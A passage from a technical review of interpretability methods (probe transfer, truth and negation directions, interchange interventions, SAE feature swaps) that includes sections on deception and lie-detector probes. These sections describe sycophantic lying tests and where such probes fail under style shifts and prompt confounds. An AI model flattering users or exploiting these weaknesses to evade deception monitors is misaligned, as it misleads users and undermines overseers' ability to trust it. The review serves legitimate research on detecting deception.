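|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shared direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed direction | 0.75 | 0 | −1 |

Real populations of neurons can have partly reversed directions. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze* describes a classifier that learned from hippocampal activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. It scored 0.73 when applied to activity for the position of the prey the person had chosen to pursue, and 0.32 for the prey the person had not chosen. Both scores were far from those obtained with shuffled labels. A score well below 0.5 means the information carries over with its sign reversed.

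The two measures can disagree. If B's true and false points were at (5, 0) and (3, 0), the parallelism score would be 1, but a probe trained on A would classify both points as true. Many studies avoid this problem by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher probe output than a randomly chosen false one. The AUROC is 1 in this example, while guessing would give 0.5 and a complete reversal would give 0. A probe with a high AUROC can still fail as a detector in a new condition, because its threshold may be wrong there.

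The cosine between two probes can mislead when activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and activations have a variance of 1 on the first unit and 0.01 on the second. The cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposite. But they mostly agree, because the second unit hardly varies. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting the cosine by the covariance of the test data. In this example, the weighted cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83. In their experiments on truth, the weighted cosine between two probes explained 98% of the variance in how well one worked on the other's data, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

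### What the probe learns by itself

A probe is a trained classifier, so some of its accuracy may come from memorising the training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring this with control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build a control task for a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence, so "walk" might always be an adverb and "dog" always a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech.

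Low selectivity, a small gap between a probe's scores on the real task and on a control task with random labels, can be hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Yet other evidence in the paper suggested that this probe was the most selective of those compared. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone.

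Control tasks also miss cues in the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, the score of a classifier that sees only the letter and word sequences of the input. The comparison is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. An earlier study had read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg's text-only classifiers reached 92% to 98% on the same conversations. Language models had written the conversations to reveal these attributes, so the high accuracies can't show whether the chat model represents its user. They don't show that it lacks such a representation, either.

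### Why training might produce a shared direction

A network need not use the same direction in every condition, since separate directions can also support correct answers. Johnston and Fusi (2023) find that shared directions emerge in feedforward networks trained on many tasks at once. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2025) proves a related result for networks that accumulate noisy evidence.

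In this setting, a hidden point x has D coordinates. The network receives noisy, scrambled measurements of x and has to answer N yes-or-no questions at once, each about which side of a flat boundary x lies on. Because of the noise, the best possible answer to each question is a probability, which depends on the distance from x to the boundary. Suppose D = 2 and the questions are whether x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are positive. If the probabilities imply that x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ − x₂ = 0.1, then x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.2. A network that answers both questions optimally must therefore contain an estimate of both coordinates.

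The theorem requires at least D questions whose boundaries face in enough different directions. For common output functions, a linear probe can then approximately read the coordinates from the network's internal state. With many more questions than coordinates, the coordinates also lie along perpendicular directions. The noise is essential because without it the best answers are just 0 or 1, which don't show distance from the boundaries.

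Vafidis and colleagues tested whether probes carry over in recurrent networks with D = 2. They fitted probes for the coordinates on three quadrants of the plane and tested them on the fourth. The probes explained a median of 96% of the variance, compared with 97% for probes fitted on all four quadrants. In further tests with more coordinates, probes carried over poorly when there were fewer tasks than coordinates.

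Learning can have a similar effect in animals. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys learned a task in which each coloured stimulus indicated one of two contexts. Early on, how well neurons distinguished the contexts for one pair of colours was not significantly correlated with how well they did so for another pair (r = −0.15). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a classifier trained on one set of stimuli worked on the other.

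The theorem covers questions that the network answers at the same time. Vafidis and colleagues note that networks that handle one task at a time, depending on context, typically don't develop these layouts. It is therefore unclear whether the result applies to something like truth in a language model, because truth may matter for only some of the words the model predicts.

### Truth and negation

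Truth is the property that researchers have tested most thoroughly for transfer. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers that could tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such classifiers did much worse on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, reported linear directions that did carry over between quite different statements. Garg sets their accuracies beside the floor for the same transfers:

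| Trained on | Tested on | Text only | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Wording can't explain the results in the first two rows, because a text-only classifier performs at chance on both. The last two rows show how a probe can learn the wrong thing. A probe can succeed on the "larger than" statements by checking whether the first number is larger, but this check is wrong for every "smaller than" statement. Training on statements together with their opposites makes this shortcut useless, which probably explains the good results in the first two rows.

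Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained the failures on negation with two directions. In a simplified version, let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then

t g + t p q

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose meaning flips under negation. If g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), affirmative statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negated ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is the layout with separate directions, turned by 45°. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds w = (1, 1) and can only guess about negated ones, while a probe trained on both finds g.

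More generally, a probe trained on affirmative statements finds g + q, and its output for a true negated statement is ‖g‖² − ‖q‖², so it carries over to negated statements if g is longer than q and its answers reverse if q is longer. Poulis and colleagues measured the two directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." At layer 7, q explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and g about 10%. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on affirmative statements, but their AUROC on negated ones was close to 0. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, g and q each explained about 33%. By the middle layers g dominated, and the probes carried over well.

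A test at a single layer can therefore support either conclusion about negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, and tests this by comparing Llama models of increasing capability. But size alone doesn't explain the results, because Marks and Tegmark's probe did worse on negated statements about cities in the 70B model than in the 13B one. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a probe for medical statements carried over to other writing styles and specialties, and less consistently to other collections of questions, but failed on negation.

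### One general direction or several narrow ones

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that truth has no single direction. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Probes for similar datasets worked on each other's data, but most other combinations did much worse. The cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh didn't fix this, and neither did searching for the best weighted sum of the other six probes.

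The cosines are weaker evidence than the failed transfers. In this 3,584-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so two probes with a cosine of 0.3 would still be much more similar than random directions. These are also ordinary cosines, which Ying and colleagues found unreliable.

Ying and colleagues found much broader transfer. They wrote true and false statements of four kinds (definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction) and adapted a fifth set about ethical behaviour from an existing dataset. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They also tested two kinds of lying:

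- In the sycophancy test, the model first answered a science question on its own. It then saw the question again, with a note from a user who claimed expertise and gave an answer. Changing its answer to match the user's counted as lying.
- In the second test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as a lie.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these tests. The second test's result is hard to interpret because, with its labels, a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0. The sycophancy result is a clearer failure, and may be partly due to the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

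A probe trained on all of these datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even where probes trained on a single dataset fail to find it. But the combined probe had seen examples from each dataset, so it is like the probe along (1, 1) in the four-point example. Its success shows that one direction can separate true from false on all of them, which would also be true if that direction were just a sum of narrow ones. Both results can be correct, because Azizian and colleagues asked a different question, whether a direction found using only the other tasks works on a new one.

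Ying and colleagues also looked for narrow directions. They removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe was accurate on the dataset it was trained on but close to chance on the others. They think directions of every degree of generality coexist, and say the most general ones might only be sums of narrower ones. Only interventions can show which directions the model uses.

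The number of training tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer. Suppose each task's truth direction has a shared part, which makes up 10% of its squared length, and a separate part at right angles to the shared part and to every other task's separate part. Averaging the directions shrinks the separate parts and preserves the shared one. The cosine between the average direction and the shared part is 0.32 for one task, 0.63 for six and 0.90 for 40. Six tasks may therefore be too few to reveal a weak shared direction.

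"Truth" also means different things in these studies. Azizian and colleagues predicted whether the model's own answer was right, which a probe can do partly by detecting how difficult the question is. Poulis and colleagues labelled statements that the model only read, but their probes trained on simple statements about cities still did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two reached an AUROC of only 0.57, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The direction also depended on the prompt. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, made the probes for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original ones in the early and middle layers.

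Representations of truth can also drift very far during a conversation, according to work by Lampinen and colleagues (2026) cited in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). A probe tested only on isolated statements may therefore become unreliable after several exchanges.

### Probes for deception

Deception probes are meant to detect whether a model is misleading someone, which is broader than whether a statement is true. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested such probes on models of four sizes. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles not in the training data. A single direction reached only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with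 five or more dimensions recovered the signal. Kumar therefore rejects the idea that a single direction represents deception.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 2,000 probes. The best universal probe improved performance over the baseline by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 is a best case, because it comes from choosing the probes after seeing the results. The design of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, accounted for 70.6% of the variation between probes. This is a warning sign, because a deception probe shouldn't depend so heavily on how the prompt is written.

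### A confound in every condition

Transfer tests can't rule out a confound that is present in every condition. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish lies from honest answers in one of three subjects (geography, science and history) and tested it on the other two. But every lie followed a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the game would carry over perfectly. CCGP and the parallelism score could both be 1, and adding subjects such as chemistry or music would not reveal the confound. The paper acknowledges the problem and suggests a stricter test in which the format of the lie changes.

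The remedy is to vary the suspected confound separately from the property, as in a crossed design. Von Klinski and colleagues did this with 8,916 responses from three language models. Each model answered factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, the system prompt alone predicted whether an answer was true. They therefore placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so that a probe could no longer succeed by detecting the persona. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, especially in this version of the test.

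To find out what the probes were tracking instead, they built three datasets in which truth and a rival property point in opposite directions:

| Rival property | How the dataset opposes it to truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more likely than the right one |
| The persona's belief | The model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to express it |
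| Following instructions | The prompt asks for square brackets; the right answer appears as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]" |

Opposing the two properties is more informative than making them independent. The AUROC of a probe that tracks only the rival property falls towards 0 when the two are opposed, whereas it would be 0.5 if they were independent, the same as for a probe that detects nothing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

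Analysts can also test for a suspected confound by building it into a control task. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, which measures how much position alone can explain. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they detected more than position.

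These designs deal only with confounds that someone has thought of. Von Klinski and colleagues also introduce a probe that passed all three of their tests, but its training data included answers that conflict with instructions, so the test with the brackets was less new to it than to the other eight probes. A dataset built around a fourth rival property, chosen after the probe was trained, would be a fairer test.

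## Testing whether the network uses the shared representation

A probe can succeed on information that the rest of the network does not use. Suppose two units both output 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, in every language and format, but only the first affects later layers. A probe trained on the second unit will work perfectly in new languages and formats, yet changing that unit has no effect on the network's answers. To tell the two units apart, an analyst has to change their activations and observe the output.

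Ablation, steering and patching can help test whether the network uses the shared representation. Ablation removes part of the activation h. Steering adds a vector v to h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Patching replaces part of the activation in one run with the same part from another run. All three can show that a representation affects the output, but a higher-level representation should pass a more specific test. If a variable represents the meaning of a sentence, replacing its value with the value from another sentence should change the output just as that change of meaning would.

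### Swapping one variable between two runs

An interchange intervention is a patch with a prediction attached. It uses two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Write the high-level account as a small algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "find the city's continent, then name it".
2. Run the network on the source and record the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable.
3. Run the network on the base, but put the source's value in that part before the later layers run.
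4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs on which the outputs agree. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) give an example with cities. The base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". If the swapped part holds the continent, the network should answer "Asia". The source value comes from a real run because, as they point out, most conceivable interventions would set an activation to values that no input produces. This precaution covers only the swapped part, though, because the patched activation as a whole mixes two runs, and the network may never produce that mixture on its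 own.

Anthropic's researchers made similar swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompts about the opposite of "small". When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the word for "cold", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. These results are much stronger evidence of a shared representation than the overlap between active features, because features taken from a prompt in one language had the predicted effect on prompts in another.

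### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Copying the entire activation for Tokyo into the run on Paris would also produce "Asia", but it would change the country, language and time zone as well. RAVEL therefore requires a swap of the continent to change answers about the continent and leave all other answers unchanged. After the swap, the network should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

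The Cause score is the proportion of tests in which the target attribute changes to the source's value. The Iso score is the proportion in which another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. For two cities that differ in every attribute, the ideal results would be:

| What the analyst copies | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
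|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The whole activation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the continent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A Disentangle score of 0.5 is therefore no achievement.

The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For cities, it has 3,552 names, six attributes and 150 prompt templates. One version of the test holds out some names during training and another holds out some templates, so a method can't succeed by memorising either. The researchers keep mainly prompts that the model answers correctly without intervention.

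A low score may be due to the network rather than the method. For example, a city's country determines its continent, so if the network derives the continent from the country, no swap can change the country and preserve the continent. Huang and colleagues treat such failures as evidence of how the network organises facts.

### Learning where to make the swap

A swap is easy when one unit holds the variable. When the variable lies along a direction, only the component in that direction should change. Suppose the base activation is (3, 1), the source activation is (1, 5) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The base extends 2.6 along the direction and the source extends 4.6. The patched activation is

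(3, 1) + (4.6 − 2.6) × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6)

This extends 4.6 along the direction, like the source. Its component at right angles, along (0.8, −0.6), is still 1.8, as in the base.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds the direction by training. The analyst proposes an algorithm and uses it to calculate what the network should output after each of many swaps. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust a rotation of the activation space until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates produces those outputs. In the original version, the analyst had to find the right number of coordinates by trial and error. The version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns a mask that selects them. The version that did best on the RAVEL benchmark,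 with Llama 2 7B, trains the swap both to change the target attribute and to leave other attributes unchanged.

An SAE can also supply the coordinates, but unlike a rotation it has no exact inverse, so converting an activation to SAE features and back changes it even without a swap. Analysts can correct for this by adding the reconstruction error back afterwards.

A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the variable is as high-level as its name suggests. The original experiments found perfect alignments for whether two items are equal and for whether one word entails another. On closer inspection, the representation of entailment broke down into representations of the individual words, but the representation of equality did not break down into representations of the items.

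### Heads that cause an answer and heads that recognise a concept

A network may have an invariant representation of a concept but not use it to do the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this by selecting attention heads for their effect on the answer and, separately, for their invariance.

The experiment used prompts that teach a task by example, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". The prompts covered seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tense and plurals. Each concept appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. There were 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of concept and format, or 1,050 in all. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and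 72B.

To measure a head's effect, the researchers spoiled the examples in a prompt so that they no longer showed a consistent relation, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If y is the correct answer, the effect on one prompt is

P(y | spoiled prompt, head replaced) − P(y | spoiled prompt)

If the replacement raises the probability of "dirty" from 5% to 25%, the effect is 0.20. The effect was averaged over prompts, concepts and formats, and the sum of the top heads' outputs was called a function vector.

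To measure invariance, they used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They also gave each pair a 1 if the two prompts had the same concept, whatever the format, and a 0 otherwise. The head's score is

ρ(similarity of outputs, same concept)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. The sum of the top heads' outputs by this measure is a concept vector. A toy example with four prompts shows how the score works:

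| Pair of prompts | Same concept | Concept head | Format head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Synonym open-ended, synonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open-ended, synonym open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, synonym multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Antonym open-ended, synonym multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
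| Antonym multiple-choice, synonym open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score | | 1 | −0.5 |

A head with a constant output gets no score at all, because its similarities don't vary, so the measure builds in some selectivity.

This measure ensures less invariance to format than it seems to. With 1,050 prompts, about a third of the pairs that share a concept also share a format. A head whose outputs are alike only when both the concept and the format match would therefore score 0.54, even though it has no invariance to format. The full set of similarities is better evidence. In it, concept vectors cluster by concept across formats, and function vectors cluster by format. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average cosine similarity within the same type of format was 0.90 for function vectors and 0.55 for concept vectors, so concept vectors also carry some information about format. Function vectors for the same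 concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

The two methods also chose different heads. This table shows how many heads appeared in both lists:

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The five most invariant heads never overlap with the five most influential. But Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of five would almost never overlap either. The top 100 heads by each measure share 28, more than the roughly ten that two random sets of 100 would share.

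### Steering with both kinds of vector

Opiełka and colleagues then added the vectors to the model's activations on ambiguous prompts. Each prompt had three examples of a concept such as antonyms, followed by two English–French translations and a new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B without the added vectors gave a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French word, and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The next table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

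| Format that supplied the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards the beginnings of French antonyms ("sucré" and "doux"). The one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the bracket that precedes an answer letter. Function vectors are therefore closer to equivariant, and concept vectors are closer to invariant.

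"Sweet" is an English word, so the concept vector could represent "English antonym" instead of "antonym". The researchers checked this with Spanish prompts, where concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive).

Averaged over concepts, function vectors had a larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors had a smaller but more consistent effect. Concept vectors failed when the prompt contained no examples. Adding the antonym concept vector to a prompt with only a query word had almost no effect, while a function vector alone could make the network do the task. The concept vector seems to strengthen a concept already present in the prompt, which also explains why its heads had little effect on spoiled prompts.

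Patching within one format may favour heads tied to that format. To test this, the researchers patched head outputs from one format into another in Llama 3.1 70B. For all six combinations, the five heads with the largest effects included one to four of the original function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads. The evidence is uneven, however, because the strongest head had an average effect of 0.41 from French to English and 0.23 from multiple-choice to English, but only 0.01 or 0.02 when the target was multiple-choice.

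Nearly perpendicular vectors can convey the same concept to later layers. Suppose the vectors from two formats are (0.3, 1, 0) and (0.3, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is only 0.08, but they have the same effect on a concept that later layers read from the first number. Opiełka and colleagues infer from the low similarity that function vectors have no format-independent concept that a linear method could find. This inference is too strong, because a small shared component could account for the transfer.

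The researchers suggest either that concept-vector heads detect the task and function-vector heads carry it out, or that the two sets work independently and the concept-vector heads are a backup. Removing heads could help decide between these explanations. If the concept-vector heads feed the function-vector heads, removing them should change what the function-vector heads output. If they are a backup, removing them should matter only once the function-vector heads have been removed. The researchers haven't run this test, and they patched heads one at a time, which can miss heads that matter only as a group. Their invariance score is also designed to find heads that encode all seven concepts, so it could miss a head that is invariant only for antonyms.

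### Steering where decoding fails

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reports a mismatch in the other direction. Nadaf tested six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on 12 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and the first letter of a word. Nadaf's function vectors are the average activation on prompts with examples minus the average on prompts without them. To see whether the model already held the answer, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activation at an earlier layer.

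Counting any accuracy above 0.10 as success, the 72 combinations of task and model divided as follows:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| The logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| The logit lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected more cases in which the answer was readable but steering failed. In ten cases, steering worked but the lens failed to read the answer. The most striking was capital cities in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where steering reached an accuracy of 0.88 and the lens 0.056. Nadaf then trained a small neural network as a probe, with a control task to catch shortcuts, and the probe found the answer in five of the ten cases.

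Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The steering score counts the answer anywhere in the first five tokens, while the lens score counts only the answer's first token at the next position. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so a correct first token should show up there. Even after steering, though, the lens decoded the right capital at most 7.8% of the time at any layer. The score for the first-letter task is especially lenient, because a single letter can easily turn up in an unrelated word. The ten cases therefore don't establish that the answers are hidden, but they do show that failing to decode an answer is poor evidence that a direction has no effect.

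Nadaf also found that function vectors carried over well between prompt templates. For antonyms in the base Llama model, accuracy was 0.74 with the original template and 0.74 with others. This seems to contradict Opiełka and colleagues, but the tests differ in ways that could explain the results:

- Nadaf's templates include "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", which vary much less than a switch to French or to multiple choice.
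- All of them name the task, so the concept is in the prompt before any steering.
- Subtracting the average for prompts without examples should cancel much of what the template contributes, whereas adding up head outputs keeps it.

The study also supports the earlier caution about angles. After Nadaf controlled for which task two vectors came from, their cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variance in how well they transferred.

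### Swapping features between languages

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether features active in two languages are interchangeable. They had five models solve school mathematics problems step by step in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 of the 250. At each of 78 layers across the five models, they trained an ordinary TopK SAE with 128 active features and a second SAE with an extra contrastive loss.

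The contrastive loss rewards similar codes for activations from the same problem, in any language and at any position. Leaving out a tiny constant, the loss for activation i is

−log [ Σ exp(s_ij / 0.1) over same-problem activations j ÷ Σ exp(s_ik / 0.1) over all other activations k ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two codes. With one activation from the same problem and one from another, similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.02. If both similarities are 0.7, the loss is 0.69. Training minimises the sum of this loss and the usual reconstruction loss.

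The causal test works as follows:

1. Encode an activation from one language (the target) and one from another language's solution to the same problem (the donor).
2. Find the features that are active in both codes.
3. Give those features the donor's values and leave the rest of the target's code alone. A target code of (3, 1, 2, 0) and a donor code of (5, 2, 0, 4) produce (5, 2, 2, 0).
4. Decode the result and add back the part of the target activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct.
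5. Continue the run, and compare the next-token probabilities at the end of the reasoning with those of the normal run.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. Bogdanov and Huang subtract the divergence for swaps within one language, which is close to zero, and then divide by the number of shared features. They treat lower values as better.

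The expected result of this test is no change, unlike in an interchange intervention, so features that the model ignores would pass it perfectly. The researchers therefore also swapped in values from different problems and random values. Values from different problems were more disruptive than the original swap in 12 of 14 comparisons (seven layers with two SAEs each), and random values were more disruptive in 13.

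With the ordinary SAE, Gemma 3 4B shared 87–96% of its active features between languages, while Llama 3.2 3B shared only 4–6%. In both Qwen3 models, sharing rose with depth, from 11–16% at the first layer tested to more than half at the last.

The contrastive SAE made the codes for different languages geometrically more similar at nearly every layer, as measured by centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall pattern of similarities in two sets of activations. But this didn't reliably make the features more interchangeable. By the researchers' measure, interchangeability improved at all 14 layers of Qwen3-4B and at none of the 16 in Gemma. In Llama, it improved at only 7 of 17 layers, although geometric similarity rose by as much as 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

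### What dividing by shared features does

The contrastive loss tends to increase the number of shared features, and the disruption score is the divergence divided by that number. Suppose swapping 20 features causes a divergence of 0.4, or 0.02 per feature. If another 20 features become shared but swapping them has no effect, the score halves to 0.01, even though the swap disrupts the model just as much.

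Multiplying the published scores by the number of shared features undoes the division:

| Model | Layers improved, per shared feature | Layers improved, total disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7 of 17 | 2 of 17, with 2 ties |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

At layer 25 of Llama, for example, the disruption per feature fell from 0.0094 to 0.0051, but the number of shared features rose from about 6.5 to 19, so the total disruption rose from 0.06 to 0.10. Dividing by the number of shared features therefore favours the contrastive SAE, and most of its apparent success in Llama depends on that division. The result for Qwen mostly holds without it.

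Bogdanov and Huang also looked at total disruption, without dividing by the number of features, averaged over groups of layers. Where the ordinary SAE shared between 15% and 60% of its features, total disruption fell from 0.43 to 0.25. Where it shared less than 15%, total disruption rose from 0.20 to 0.30, even though the score per feature improved slightly.

Total disruption isn't a fair measure either, since swapping more features is a bigger intervention. It would be fairer to swap equal numbers of features or change the activation by equal amounts. Comparing different swaps within each SAE partly addresses the problem. In all seven layers tested, swapping in features from a different problem was more disruptive than swapping in features from the same problem in another language, and this gap was proportionally larger with the contrastive SAE. Its shared features therefore seem more specific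 to the problem, even in Gemma, where swapping them is also more disruptive overall.

Another difficulty is that step 4 of the swap leaves in place whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct, so a worse SAE may swap less of the activation and cause less disruption. The two largest improvements in Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.042 to 0.003 and from 0.043 to 0.003 per feature, came at layers where the contrastive SAE's reconstruction loss was 3.2 and 4.2 times that of the ordinary SAE. The main test also gave the SAEs raw activations, although they were trained on rescaled ones. When the researchers rescaled the activations for the test too, the same SAE still did better at both Qwen layers, but the ranking reversed at three of the four Llama and Phi layers.

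Even where the swaps work, the shared variable may not represent mathematical reasoning. Bogdanov and Huang examined the most consistently shared features at four layers. Most responded to the full stop or colon around the final answer, and others responded to the verb that introduces the answer or to the start of a step. These features don't depend on the language, but they mark the structure of the text more than the steps of the solution.

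### Can any network be made to fit any algorithm?

DAS restricts its search to rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the search can always succeed if the alignment map can instead be any reversible function from activations to a new set of coordinates.

The problem appears in a small network that receives two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 if they differ. Its hidden layer has a single unit whose value is 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the input, and later layers map that value to the answer.

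| Hidden activation | Input (a, b) | Output | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

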